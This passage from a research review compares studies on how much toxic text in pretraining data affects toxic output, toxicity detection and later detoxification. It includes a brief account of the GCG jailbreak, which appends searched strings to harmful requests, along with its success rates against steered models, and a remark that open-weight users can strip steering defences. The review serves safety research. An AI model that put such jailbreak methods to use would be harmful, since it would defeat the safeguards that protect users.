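Welbl and colleagues trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on the original C4 and on versions filtered at 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. Very few documents in C4 scored above 0.5, so nearly all the documents these filters removed were harmless or borderline, judging by their scores.

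Toxic generation still fell considerably. The table shows the percentage of prompts from RealToxicityPrompts with at least one toxic continuation. The last column gives the equivalent figure for text the models wrote without a prompt.

| Training data | Documents kept | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | No prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4, no further filter | 100% | 87% | 44% | 16% |
| T = 0.2 | 85% | 63% | 28% | 9% |
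| T = 0.1 | 57% | 56% | 20% | 11% |
| T = 0.05 | 22% | 41% | 17% | 4% |

The filter at 0.2 produced more than half of the reduction on both kinds of prompt. The stricter filters removed another 63% of the corpus but added a smaller reduction. Without a prompt, the model filtered at 0.1 did slightly worse than the one filtered at 0.2, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

When Longpre and colleagues removed a similar amount of C4 (14.2%, at T = 0.7), the rate on toxic prompts fell by 13 points, compared with 24 points here. Their filter kept every document that scored between 0.5 and 0.7, while the filter at 0.2 removed all of them. A filter's effect therefore depends on how toxic the remaining text is, as well as on how much text it removes.

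The standard test may understate how much these filters reduced toxic generation. It stops each continuation after 20 tokens, sometimes in the middle of a word, and the fragment can look like a swear word. Welbl and colleagues repeated the test with up to 100 tokens and removed any unfinished sentence at the end. In this version, the strictest filter lowered the rate from 86% to 24% on toxic prompts and from 37% to 4% on non-toxic ones.

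People also graded the output, as a check on using Perspective for both filtering and grading. For each model, at least three annotators judged whether each of 300 continuations added to the toxicity of its prompt. Their average ratings largely matched the Perspective scores, so the filters did reduce toxicity that people recognise.

A separate test used tweets as prompts and 100 continuations per group. The strictest filter lowered the average human rating from 0.11 to 0.02 for tweets in African-American English and from 0.10 to 0.04 for tweets in white-aligned English. The standard errors are between 0.02 and 0.04, so neither drop is conclusive on its own.

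Annotators' judgments differed most from Perspective's scores on the filtered models' highest-scoring output. After strong interventions, annotators judged that most of the continuations scoring above 0.75 were harmless. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the unfiltered model's continuations that scored above 0.5, but in 30.2% of those from the model filtered at 0.05. By flagging harmless text, Perspective can therefore also make a filter look less effective than it is.

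### Replacing toxic text

In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) divided a corpus of web pages, books and other sources into 2,000-token samples and scored each for toxicity with Perspective. They replaced samples above a threshold with the same amount of non-toxic text, which kept the size of the corpus constant.

They tested three thresholds on a model with 357 million parameters. Each version trained on 96 million samples, or about 190 billion tokens. The toxic generation column uses the same measure as before but combines toxic and non-toxic prompts.

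| Threshold | Samples replaced | Toxic generation | Accuracy on general tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 36% | 47.5% |
| 0.5 | 4.1% | 29% | 48.0% |
| 0.4 | 8.1% | 25% | 47.4% |
| 0.35 | 8.1% to 14.9% | 23% | 48.0% |

Toxic generation fell at every step. The amount of training text stayed the same, so a smaller corpus cannot be the cause. The threshold of 0.5 had a similar effect in larger models, lowering the rate by 17% to 19% with 1.3 billion parameters and by 20% with 8.3 billion.

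General ability hardly changed either. The five general tasks covered common sense, predicting the end of a passage and drawing inferences from text.

### Does filtering weaken general ability?

Evidence from a much larger corpus also suggests that a strict filter need not make a model worse in general. *Dolma* (2024) describes an open corpus of three trillion tokens. Its developers trained one classifier for hate and another for sexual or otherwise explicit content, and compared two thresholds on web text. A threshold of 0.4 removed 5.5% to 7.3% of the content, and a threshold of 0.0004 removed 29.1% to 34.9%.

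Models trained on the more strictly filtered text generally did better on downstream tasks. The developers still chose the looser filter for the corpus because they needed enough tokens. They compared general performance, so their results don't show how either filter affected toxic generation or toxicity identification.

This result seems to contradict the losses in question answering that Longpre and colleagues found. But their filter removed whole documents, while the Dolma filter removes individual sentences, so a novel with one obscene scene stays in the corpus without the offending sentences. The difference in results fits the idea that the losses came from removing long, well-written documents. But the corpora, classifiers and tests also differ, so a direct comparison would have to apply both methods to the same text.

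Very strict document filtering clearly harms performance. Welbl and colleagues' unfiltered model was 50.1% accurate on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Accuracy fell to 48.5% with filtering at T = 0.2, 43.9% at T = 0.1 and 34.9% at T = 0.05. An unfiltered model with 417 million parameters reached 41.9%, so the strictest filter reduced accuracy more than a 70% cut in model size did.

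### What the models could still recognise

Welbl and colleagues tested toxicity identification by training a linear classifier on the models' internal representations. The classifier reached an F1 score of 0.78 with the unfiltered model and 0.73 with the model filtered at 0.05. The filtered model therefore kept most of the features that a simple classifier needs, even though the filter had removed 78% of the documents. The small drop may have little to do with toxic text, since this filter also damaged the model's general ability.

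The effect on prediction error was much more specific to toxic text. At T = 0.2, the error on C4 documents with a toxicity score below 0.1 rose only from 2.30 to 2.33, while the error on documents that scored 0.5 or more rose from 2.62 to 3.16. The larger increase is equivalent to choosing among about 24 equally likely tokens at each step instead of 14.

If models learn to recognise toxicity by learning to predict toxic text, as Li and colleagues propose, the model trained on data filtered at 0.2 should also be worse at identification. Welbl and colleagues give a classifier result only for the filter at 0.05, so their experiment doesn't show whether it is. Poor prediction might even help a model recognise abuse, because abusive text would stand out as unusually improbable.

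Prabhumoye and colleagues tested identification with questions from Social Bias Frames, which asked whether a text was offensive, was an intentional insult, contained lewd language, and targeted a group or an individual. The prompt included 32 labelled examples, and the models had no fine-tuning. The next table gives the average AUC in percent for models trained on unfiltered data and on data in which samples scoring above 0.5 had been replaced. The last column is for models trained on the toxic samples with written labels, a method described below.

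| Parameters | Training samples | Unfiltered | Toxic samples replaced | Toxic samples labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 357 million | 96 million | 50.6 | 51.2 | 50.2 |
| 357 million | 150 million | 50.0 | 52.2 | 51.1 |
| 1.3 billion | 96 million | 53.0 | 55.9 | 53.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 150 million | 53.8 | 53.2 | 54.9 |
| 8.3 billion | 150 million | 54.7 | 61.0 | 61.7 |

In four of the five comparisons, the model trained without the toxic samples did better than the unfiltered one, the opposite of what Longpre and colleagues found. But the smaller models did little better than the 50% expected from random guessing, and their scores varied for no clear reason. In another test of a 357-million-parameter model, changing only how many harmless samples carried a label moved the AUC from 52.6% to 47.6%. The two stricter filters on the same model gave 50.0% and 50.4%, so these results don't show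 whether there is a trend.

The gain of 6.3 points in the largest model is harder to dismiss. Prabhumoye and colleagues suggest that toxic sentences are more surprising to a model trained without them. That would not explain why the labelled model gained seven points, since its training data included the toxic samples. The unfiltered model may instead have scored unusually low. It scored only 0.9 points higher than the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on the same number of samples, but was more than ten points more accurate on the general tasks.

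Another of their tests suggests the opposite. They removed the 2.5% of documents that scored above 0.5 without replacing them, and the 357-million-parameter model's score fell 8% on bias detection but only 1% on general tasks. If its starting AUC was about 50%, like those of the other models this size, an 8% loss would put it at about 46%, below random guessing. In that case, the drop isn't good evidence of a lost ability, because the model could barely detect bias to begin with.

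HateBERT, a model from 2021, offers clearer evidence that abusive text can help models identify toxicity. Its developers continued the pretraining of BERT, a language model often used for classification, on 43.4 million tokens from Reddit communities banned for hateful, offensive or abusive content. According to *Comparing the Performance of NLP Toolkits and Evaluation measures in Legal Tech* (2021), HateBERT outperformed ordinary BERT on OffensEval, AbusEval and HatEval. The amount of Reddit text was less than 1% of the amount of 4chan text in Li and colleagues' largest mixture.

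However, ordinary BERT had neither the abusive text nor the extra training on informal comments. Comparing HateBERT with a BERT model given the same amount of extra training on posts from well-moderated Reddit communities would show how much of the gain came from the abusive text. HateBERT also has only one level of exposure above the baseline, so it can't show whether more abusive text would help further.

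### Keeping toxic text and labelling it

Several researchers have tried to keep the possible benefits of training on toxic text without making the model more likely to write it. They train the model on toxic text that they have labeled as toxic. When someone uses the model, a label for harmless text steers it away from abuse.

Prabhumoye and colleagues compared numerical labels, such as "toxicity: 0.1", with short sentences, such as "This is a non-toxic post". They labelled 90% of the toxic samples and some of the harmless ones. With sentence labels in training and a non-toxic label before each prompt, toxic generation fell by about 61% on average across the four smaller configurations. Replacing samples with toxicity scores above 0.5 reduced it by only about 17%. Without a label at the start of the prompt, the labelled models improved less than the filtered ones. The researchers warn that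 a user could use a toxic label to request toxic text.

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, compared filtering with a similar method called conditional training. They trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens from the Pile, and scored every sentence with Detoxify, a toxicity classifier. For conditional training, they put a marker before each sentence to show whether its score was acceptable. For filtering, they removed documents with a high average score and repeated the rest to keep the training length constant.

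Text generated without a prompt had an average toxicity score of 0.0141 for the standard model and 0.0011 for the conditional model, which is 92% lower. Filtering was also effective, and Korbak and colleagues call it a strong baseline. They tried several filter thresholds but plotted the scores without listing them, so it is unclear exactly how much the score changed from one threshold to the next.

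Korbak and colleagues fine-tuned their models on GLUE, a set of language tests that includes sentiment and inference. Conditional training came closest to the standard model, followed by filtering. GLUE doesn't include toxicity classification, so these results don't show whether the markers preserved that ability.

They also trained standard models for half or nine tenths of the usual length, then added the markers for the rest of training. These models wrote more toxic text than the one trained with markers from the start. The models were very small, but the result suggests that late correction may be less effective than early labelling. This matters for Longpre and colleagues' advice to keep toxic text in pretraining and reduce toxic generation later.

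Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) extended this approach to a 1.7-billion-parameter model in *Safety Pretraining*. They scored web text for safety risk with two kinds of classifier and used the higher score. They then used a language model to rewrite potentially harmful material in an educational context, producing about 100 billion tokens. For example, a web page about a postcard of a lynching became a conversation between a parent and child about racism. They also turned the highest-risk texts into conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request.

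A tag in the training data marked potentially harmful passages. When the trained model generates text, a search procedure favours continuations that make the tag unlikely. The procedure uses the model's ability to identify harmful text to prevent it from generating such text.

The full set of measures lowered the success rate of attempts to elicit harmful output from 38.8% to 8.4% without a loss on standard benchmarks, but made the model somewhat more likely to refuse harmless requests. Because the measures included filtering, rewriting, refusals and tags, the result can't show how much any risk threshold contributed. Harmful output also includes help with fraud or malware, which can be politely worded. Maini and colleagues therefore provide good evidence for an alternative to simple removal, but only indirect evidence about the share of toxic text.

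### A comparison with image models

In an experiment on image generation, models trained on more unsafe images produced more unsafe output. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, trained text-to-image models on collections in which 0%, 1.2%, 5% or 9.6% of images were unsafe, for example because they showed violence or nudity. The share of unsafe output was 16.6%, 20.6%, 25.5% and 26.4%, respectively. Nine tenths of the test prompts were attempts to elicit unsafe images. On harmless prompts, about 1% of the output was unsafe at every level.

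The proportion of unsafe images mattered more than their number. The same 96,000 unsafe images led to 20.6% unsafe output in a collection of eight million images and 26.2% in a collection of one million. Friedrich and colleagues attribute this to the training objective, which makes a model reproduce the distribution of its data.

They attribute most of the unsafe output at 0% to the image generator's ability to combine what it has learned. A model that can draw a knife, a person and red liquid may be able to draw a stabbing. Removing every image that any of four safety classifiers flagged lowered the rate only to 13.6%. Replacing the text encoder, the component that interprets the prompt, with one trained for safety lowered it to 9.6%.

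Text models may respond differently to filtering because they usually learn their language entirely from the filtered corpus. The image models used a pretrained text encoder, so filtering the images didn't affect what it had learned about violence or sex. The unsafe prompts also described what to draw, whereas a hostile sentence opening only suggests a tone. Strictly filtered text models still produce some toxic output, but their corpora probably still contain some abuse, so these results don't show what would happen with no toxic text in pretraining.

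### Where the experiments agree

Seven of the nine experiments in the table measured toxic or otherwise unsafe output, and all seven found less of it with cleaner or labelled data. Only five tested toxicity identification. Longpre and colleagues and Li and colleagues found a fairly consistent change across several levels, while the other three used a single comparison, a confounded comparison or models that performed close to chance. Far fewer studies therefore support a trade-off between reducing toxic generation and identifying toxicity than support the fall in toxic generation itself.

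| Experiment | Levels compared | Toxic or unsafe generation | Toxicity identification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | Five thresholds on two corpora | Fell with filtering | Fell with filtering |
| Li and colleagues | Six shares of 4chan text | Rose with the share | Rose with the share |
| Welbl and colleagues | Three thresholds | Fell, also in human ratings | Fell slightly at the one threshold tested |
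| Prabhumoye and colleagues | Three thresholds, with toxic text replaced | Fell with filtering | No clear trend, mostly near chance |
| Korbak and colleagues | Several thresholds, and labelling | Fell with filtering and more with labels | Not tested |
| *Dolma* | Two thresholds | Not reported | Not reported |
| HateBERT | With and without extra abusive text | Not reported | Rose, but training was also longer |
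| Maini and colleagues | Standard data and a combined set of safety measures | Harmful output fell | Not part of the main result |
| Friedrich and colleagues | Four shares of unsafe images | Rose with the share, then levelled off | Not applicable to these image generators |

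## Is an intermediate share better than none or a lot?

When a base model is used only for generation or only for identification, an extreme share of toxic text works best. Longpre and colleagues found that models generated the least toxic text under the strictest filter, on both C4 and the Pile. Identification was best with the loosest settings they tried, which were the inverse filter on C4 and the full data on the Pile. Similarly, when 4chan posts were added to C4, the C4-only model generated less toxic text than the models with added posts, while identification kept improving as the share of posts rose.

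An intermediate share can still be best for a developer who wants both abilities or who changes the model after pretraining. In the first case, whether it is best depends on how much weight the developer gives each ability. In the second, Li and colleagues found in experiments that, after most of the detoxification methods they tried, models with some 4chan data wrote clearly less toxic text than the model with none. The size of the advantage depends on the method and the prompts.

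### Weighing the two abilities

One way to combine the goals is to subtract the harm to identification from the benefit in generation:

value = G − k × L

Here G is the percentage by which a filter lowers the generation score, and L is the percentage by which it lowers the identification score. The weight k is how many points of reduction in toxic generation a developer would give up to avoid losing one point of identification.

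Longpre and colleagues did not calculate this value, but their C4 scores are enough to do so. At T = 0.5, for example, toxic generation fell by 35.0% and toxicity identification by 1.8%, so the value is 35.0 − 1.8k. The table gives the value at every C4 threshold for three choices of k.

| Filter on C4 | Value | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse (0.06) | −15.6 + 1.4k | −14.2 | −4.4 | **12.4** |
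| Full | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T = 0.95 | −0.7k | −0.7 | −5.6 | −14.0 |
| T = 0.9 | 9.0 − 0.9k | 8.1 | 1.8 | −9.0 |
| T = 0.7 | 23.8 − 1.6k | 22.2 | 11.0 | −8.2 |
| T = 0.5 | 35.0 − 1.8k | 33.2 | **20.6** | −1.0 |
| T = 0.3 | 52.1 − 5.2k | **46.9** | 10.5 | −51.9 |

The filters at T = 0.3 and T = 0.5 tie at a k of about 5, where 52.1 − 5.2k equals 35.0 − 1.8k. T = 0.3 is best below that weight, T = 0.5 is best between about 5 and about 16, and the inverse filter is best above that. The unfiltered corpus is never the best choice.

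The intermediate filter can be the best choice because stricter filtering brings a smaller reduction in toxic generation for each point of identification lost. Going from full C4 to T = 0.5 cuts toxic generation by about 19 points per point of identification lost, while going from T = 0.5 to T = 0.3 cuts it by only about 5. If the ratio were 10 throughout, the strictest filter would be best for anyone with a k below 10 and the loosest for anyone with a k above 10, so no filter in between would ever be the single best choice.

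A company that runs a public chatbot and leaves moderation to a separate classifier might set k at 1 or 2 and choose T = 0.3. A moderation team that uses its model only to label posts has little reason to care what the model would write, so it could set k at 50 or more, which favors the inverse filter. Many chatbots fall between the two because they must also notice when a user is being abusive.

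The two scores have different scales, so a k of 1 isn't neutral. A 1.8% fall in the identification score corresponds to about 14% more ranking mistakes, or roughly 8% more for each 1% fall. A developer who considers a 10% rise in ranking mistakes as bad as a 10% rise in toxic generation would therefore use a k of about 8, which favors T = 0.5.

The best filter at that weight is intermediate in strictness, but it does not leave an intermediate share of documents scoring above 0.5. Both filters remove all such documents, though T = 0.5 keeps the borderline text.

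### How firm is the case for T = 0.5?

Using the second set of results for unfiltered C4 as the baseline moves the boundaries only slightly, to about 5.2 and 17. The results for the Pile are similar. Among its thresholds, T = 0.3 is best for k below 4, T = 0.5 from 4 to about 14, and T = 0.7 from there to about 18. Above 18, the full corpus is best, but Longpre and colleagues did not train an inversely filtered Pile model to compare it with. The word-list filter does slightly better than T = 0.5 on the Pile because it reduces toxic generation more for the same loss in identification.

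The case for an intermediate share is more sensitive to the T = 0.3 model on C4, whose DynaHate scores were unusually low. If that model had lost 2.7% of its identification score, as the T = 0.3 model on the Pile did, instead of 5.2%, T = 0.3 would be the best choice up to a k of about 16.5, and the inverse filter would be best above that. T = 0.5 would not be best at any k. On the Pile, the generation scores at T = 0.5 and T = 0.3 differ by only 4.4 points, which is within the sampling error for that measure. The scores are compatible with an intermediate optimum, but one more training run could change that.

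### Steering the model away from toxicity

Longpre and colleagues suggested keeping toxic text in pretraining and reducing toxic generation later, but they did not test the second step. Li and colleagues tested it, mainly with inference-time intervention, a form of activation steering that alters the model's activations as it generates text and leaves its weights unchanged.

Li and colleagues chose the 30 attention heads, out of 384, whose activations best separated toxic from harmless text. At each new token, they shifted the activations in those heads along the toxicity direction, towards the harmless side. A larger shift suppresses more toxicity but also disturbs other features that overlap with that direction. They used shift strengths of 4, 8 and 12, and measured the side effects by the model's prediction error, or loss, on ordinary web text.

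On ToxiGen prompts, the steered models' output became less toxic as the 4chan share rose from 0% to 10%. Beyond 10%, toxicity rose again but stayed below that of the steered C4-only model. The pattern was the same at all three steering strengths, and Li and colleagues describe it as a smile-shaped curve.

The next table compares the C4-only model with the 10% model on a toxicity scale from 0 to 100. "Prompting" means an instruction to be respectful and unbiased came before the text. RTP stands for RealToxicityPrompts.

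| Method | C4 only: ToxiGen | C4 only: RTP | C4 only: loss | 10% 4chan: ToxiGen | 10% 4chan: RTP | 10% 4chan: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| Prompting | 32.12 | 31.00 | 2.62 | 29.07 | 24.84 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

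In every row except the first, the 10% model is less toxic than the C4-only model on both sets of prompts. But medium and strong steering damaged its predictions more. Its lowest toxicity scores, 2.63 and 7.11, come with a loss of 3.23, which is equivalent to choosing among about 25 equally likely tokens at each step. Without steering, the equivalent is about 14 tokens.

### Comparing models at equal cost

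It is fairer to compare the models at similar loss than at the same steering strength. The 10% model has a loss of 2.85 with medium steering, and the C4-only model has a loss of 2.88 with strong steering. At these settings, the 10% model is far less toxic on ToxiGen (8.19 against 19.82) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.28 against 13.33). Interpolating the C4-only results to a loss of 2.85 gives about 14.7 on RealToxicityPrompts, which makes the two models practically equal on that benchmark.

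The 10% model under weak steering is less toxic than the C4-only model under medium steering on both ToxiGen (16.25 against 28.31) and RealToxicityPrompts (20.09 against 20.41). It also has a lower loss, at 2.65 against 2.72. Interpolating the C4-only model's results to a loss of 2.65 widens the RealToxicityPrompts gap to nearly four points. With prompting, the 10% model is also less toxic on both datasets, with no difference in loss.

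The advantage on RealToxicityPrompts disappears under heavier steering partly because the 10% model's toxicity starts about 15 points higher on that benchmark, compared with 8 points higher on ToxiGen. Steering has to remove that extra toxicity before the model can have an advantage.

ToxiGen may also suit the method better than RealToxicityPrompts does. Li and colleagues chose the 10% model because it did best on ToxiGen after steering, and they trained their attention-head probes on ToxiGen texts. If they steered along the directions those probes found, RealToxicityPrompts is the harder test because the benefit has to carry over to other text. Choosing the 10% model by its ToxiGen results somewhat exaggerates its lead on that benchmark, but this could hardly explain the 20-point gap at medium strength. The paper has no steered results on RealToxicityPrompts for the other shares, so 10%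 may not be the best share for those prompts.

The losses also complicate the proposed explanation. If extra toxic text makes the toxicity direction less entangled with other features, steering should raise the loss less. But medium steering raised it by 0.23 in the 10% model and by 0.12 in the C4-only model. The same setting may not produce an equally large shift in both models, so it is better to compare how much toxicity steering removes for a given rise in loss. By that measure, the 10% model does better under medium steering, with its ToxiGen score falling about 18 points for every 0.1 of added loss, compared with 11 for the C4-only model. Under strong steering, both scores fall about 8 points for the same added loss.

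Li and colleagues also compared steering with the two labelling methods of Prabhumoye and colleagues. The method that uses sentences as labels was the better of the two on ToxiGen, with a score of 18.99. It scored 30.09 on RealToxicityPrompts and had a loss of 2.73. The 10% model with weak steering did better on all three measures. The gap was widest on RealToxicityPrompts, where labels barely improved on the untreated C4-only model.

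### Resistance to attacks

The researchers then attacked the models with GCG, an automated method that searches for a string of characters to add to a harmful request so that the model answers it. They used 200 requests. Without steering, the attack succeeded 80% of the time against the C4-only model and 82% against the 10% model. Strong steering lowered the rates to 46% and 38.5%.

That difference comes to 92 successes against 77. If the requests are independent samples, its standard error is about five points, so chance could produce a gap of 7.5 points. Strong steering also makes the 10% model considerably worse at predicting text, and this damage may keep it from writing a usable harmful answer. The test covered only two shares, so it can't show where an optimum might lie.

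### Fine-tuning and preference optimisation

Most developers rely on further training instead of steering. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on requests paired with good answers. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains it on pairs of answers to the same request, so that the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the other. Li and colleagues tested both with general-purpose training data at five shares of 4chan text:

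| 4chan share | Fine-tuning: ToxiGen | Fine-tuning: RTP | Fine-tuning: loss | DPO: ToxiGen | DPO: RTP | DPO: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.27 | 28.00 | 2.68 | 38.86 | 29.67 | 2.71 |
| 5% | 38.40 | 26.21 | 2.69 | 33.91 | 19.85 | 2.70 |
| 10% | 37.62 | 25.78 | 2.71 | 27.45 | 13.02 | 2.73 |
| 15% | 37.45 | 25.81 | 2.73 | 26.88 | 13.19 | 2.74 |
| 20% | 38.20 | 26.39 | 2.75 | 29.34 | 15.97 | 2.75 |

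After supervised fine-tuning, the model trained with the best share of toxic text improves on the C4-only model by less than three points on either set of prompts. An intermediate share does best, but the differences are so small that ordinary variation between training runs might produce them.

DPO has a much larger effect. Toxicity is lowest at 15% on ToxiGen and at 10% on RealToxicityPrompts, but on each benchmark the toxicity scores at these two shares differ by less than a point. The optimum is therefore a range of about 10% to 15%. Toxicity rises again at 20% but stays well below its level at 0%.

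These results are better evidence for an intermediate optimum than the steering results, because the advantage appears on both sets of prompts and the loss barely increases. Raising the share of toxic text from 0% to 10% more than halves the score on RealToxicityPrompts and increases the loss by 0.02.

The size of the effect is also a reason for caution. Compared with the untreated base models, DPO lowered the C4-only model's scores by only 2.5 points on ToxiGen and 1.5 on RealToxicityPrompts. It lowered the 10% model's scores by 22 and 33 points, although both models trained on the same preferences. Li and colleagues do not explain why the same training worked so much better on the 10% model. They also give no error estimates for these results, so it is hard to know how much of the effect would appear again in new training runs.

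### Why more is not always better

Adding toxic text to pretraining makes a model more toxic before detoxification, but it also makes that toxicity easier to remove. On ToxiGen, raising the toxic share from 0% to 10% added 8 points to the starting score, but medium steering then removed 41 points instead of 13. The final score falls as long as the amount removed grows faster than the starting score. Once the model represents toxicity well, more examples probably improve removal less, while the base model keeps getting more toxic. That would explain why the final score eventually rises again, although Li and colleagues did not test the reason and call for more work on how a feature's frequency affects how well steering controls it.

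Under this explanation, the best share could differ from 10% in other settings. Li and colleagues call 10% a sweet spot for the small models and datasets they used, and advise developers to find their own value by experiment. They also count every 4chan post as toxic. If toxicity were measured with Perspective, the figure would be only about 4%. A better detoxification method would probably change the best share too, since it could handle a more toxic starting point.

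### Does some toxic text improve general knowledge?

A modest benefit to general ability would be another argument for an intermediate share. Li and colleagues tested for one with MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, using checkpoints that had trained on the same number of tokens:

| 4chan share | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 31.2% |
| 5% | 31.5% |
| 10% | 32.1% |
| 15% | 32.4% |
| 20% | 32.8% |
| 25% | 31.4% |

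Accuracy rises by 1.6 points as the toxic share grows from 0% to 20%, then loses most of that gain at 25%. Guessing among four options would give 25% accuracy, so all six scores reflect little knowledge of the material. If the test used the full set of about 14,000 questions, the standard error is about 0.4 points for each score and almost 0.6 for the difference between two scores. No change between neighboring shares from 0% to 20% is much larger than that. The full rise is larger than question sampling alone would usually produce, but it is the largest of many possible comparisons, and the standard error doesn't include any variation between training runs.

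In the main text, Li and colleagues say that a moderate amount of toxic data can enhance general capability, but in their appendix they describe the same differences as slight fluctuations. The appendix's description fits better with the eight other benchmarks, where the average stayed flat. Even if the rise is real, it peaks at a 20% toxic share, and neither steering nor DPO worked best at that share.

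### Related tests from 2026

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) gives partial support to the idea that a model can be too sheltered from harmful text. The researchers trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. Each model saw only safe text until they added the rewritten harmful text and refusal conversations that Maini and colleagues had produced for their own safety experiments. They began adding this material at the start of training, after 20% of it, after 60%, or never. These percentages are starting times, not shares of toxic text.

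Under ordinary sampling, the base model trained only on safe text was the most likely to comply with harmful requests. The models were safest when the additions began after 20% or 60% of training. Intermediate starting points also did best after instruction tuning. After further harmless training on mathematics, starting at 20% protected best.

This experiment differs from the 4chan one in three relevant ways. Its harmful material had been rewritten, so none of the models was meant to learn from raw abuse. The safe-only model was also not trained on the examples of refusal, which could explain its weakness even if knowledge of harmful text played no role. Finally, the tests measured compliance with harmful requests, not insults or slurs. Sam and colleagues acknowledge that models given the added data earlier also received more of it, but point out that safety did not consistently rise with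 the amount.

In their probes, though, the earlier the additions began, the better a simple classifier could separate safe from harmful text using the model's activations, especially when tags marked the harmful examples. Maini and colleagues' search method, which relies on those tags, also worked best when the tags were present from the start. So the best schedule again depended on the goal, with maximum exposure best for recognising harm and intermediate exposure best for safe behavior under ordinary sampling.

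Image generation provides a counterexample. Friedrich and colleagues trained image models on data with 0% to 9.6% unsafe images, then fine-tuned them all on a small collection chosen for its visual appeal. Unsafe output rose in every model, even though four safety classifiers had judged every image in the collection safe. Among the models trained on about eight million images, the one with no unsafe training images had the largest rise, from 16.6% to 25.3%. The gap between it and the 9.6% model shrank from 9.8 points to 6.9, but the model with no unsafe training images still produced the least unsafe output.

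This fine-tuning did not aim to make the models safer, so it does not directly test what steering or DPO would do. Friedrich and colleagues also did not try post-training based on reinforcement learning. Their result shows only that further training does not automatically favor a model pretrained on some unsafe data.

They also warn that when a model's weights are public, users can remove any defense that works only during generation, such as activation steering. Without steering, the 10% 4chan model generates more toxic text than the model trained without 4chan data.

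## Does the answer depend on the size of the model?

The two main experiments each measured the effect of toxic text at a single model size, so they don't show whether the effect depends on size. Longpre and colleagues measured toxicity in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They also trained one with 20 million, but used it to study the age of training data. Li and colleagues used one model design throughout. In a smaller comparison by Prabhumoye and colleagues, removing toxic text reduced toxic generation by a similar proportion in models with 357 million to 8.3 billion parameters. Most of the evidence on how size affects toxicity identification, or the best toxic share for a model that developers will detoxify later, is indirect.

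Even the largest of these models is small by current standards. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so the 8.3-billion-parameter model needed about 1.5 × 10²² operations. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) estimates that pretraining a leading model takes about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, more than 30,000 times as many.

### Filtering at three sizes

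Prabhumoye and colleagues trained models of all three sizes on 150 million samples, or about 300 billion tokens. In the original data, 4.1% of samples scored 0.5 or more for toxicity. For each size, they compared training on this data with training on data in which they had replaced or labelled those samples. The table shows the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation, and how much each method lowered it.

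| Parameters | Original data | Toxic samples replaced | Reduction from replacing | Reduction from labels in training only | Reduction from labels in training and prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 357 million | 35% | 30% | 16.0% | 5.4% | 59.7% |
| 1.3 billion | 37% | 31% | 16.5% | 9.2% | 63.5% |
| 8.3 billion | 35% | 28% | 19.6% | 13.4% | 69.5% |

Replacing toxic samples worked slightly better in the largest model, but the gap is no bigger than other variation in the results. At 357 million parameters, for example, the reduction was 18.5% with 96 million samples and 16.0% with 150 million. A difference of three or four points between model sizes could therefore have little to do with size.

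The benefit of labels grew more clearly with model size, rising at each step in both columns. Shorter runs at the two smaller sizes also showed an increase. Larger models may be better at using information about which text is toxic, although each figure comes from one training run.

The comparison includes only two toxic shares at each model size, so it cannot show whether the dose-response curve changes shape as models get larger. It is also a poor test of toxicity identification, because most of the models scored close to chance on those questions.

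Friedrich and colleagues made a similar comparison with image generators. When they raised the share of unsafe training images from 0% to 1.2%, unsafe output rose from 16.6% to 20.6% in a model with 1.2 billion parameters and from 16.3% to 19.7% in one with 3.6 billion. Each rate has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so chance could easily explain the difference between the two increases (4.0 and 3.4 points). The larger model was only three times the size of the smaller one, so the effect could still differ over a wider range of sizes.

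### Are larger models more toxic to begin with?

*PolygloToxicityPrompts* (Jain, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) compared models of different sizes in the Pythia family, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and share their training data and most other settings. Each model wrote ten continuations for each of 5,000 English prompts, and the Perspective API scored the continuations for toxicity.

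Average toxicity rose with model size and levelled off at about 2.8 billion parameters. Models with at least one billion parameters scored at least 0.3 standard deviations higher than the smallest model, while the 2.8 billion and 12 billion parameter models differed by at most 0.1. Jain and colleagues suggest that toxicity is rare enough in the training data that only models above about one billion parameters capture it well.

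Prabhumoye and colleagues found that their model with 357 million parameters wrote toxic text as often as their model with 8.3 billion, which does not fit a threshold at one billion parameters. Differences between the tests may explain part of the disagreement. Prabhumoye and colleagues used half-sentences as prompts and allowed 20 tokens of continuation, while Jain and colleagues used prompts of about 400 tokens on average and allowed up to 512. A larger model is better at keeping up the tone of a long, hostile document, and a short test would hardly reveal this.

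Memorisation may also contribute. Jain and colleagues drew some of their prompts from the Pile, the corpus Pythia was trained on. Larger models memorise more of their training text, so they may reproduce more of the original, toxic continuations. Testing the models on prompts from text they had never seen would distinguish memorisation from a general tendency to write abuse.

An older study, *Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models* (Wang, Ping and colleagues, 2022), compared a much wider range of model sizes, from 126 million to 530 billion parameters. Large models were about as toxic as smaller ones trained on the same corpus. Together with the Pythia results, this suggests that size matters mainly among very small models, if it matters at all.

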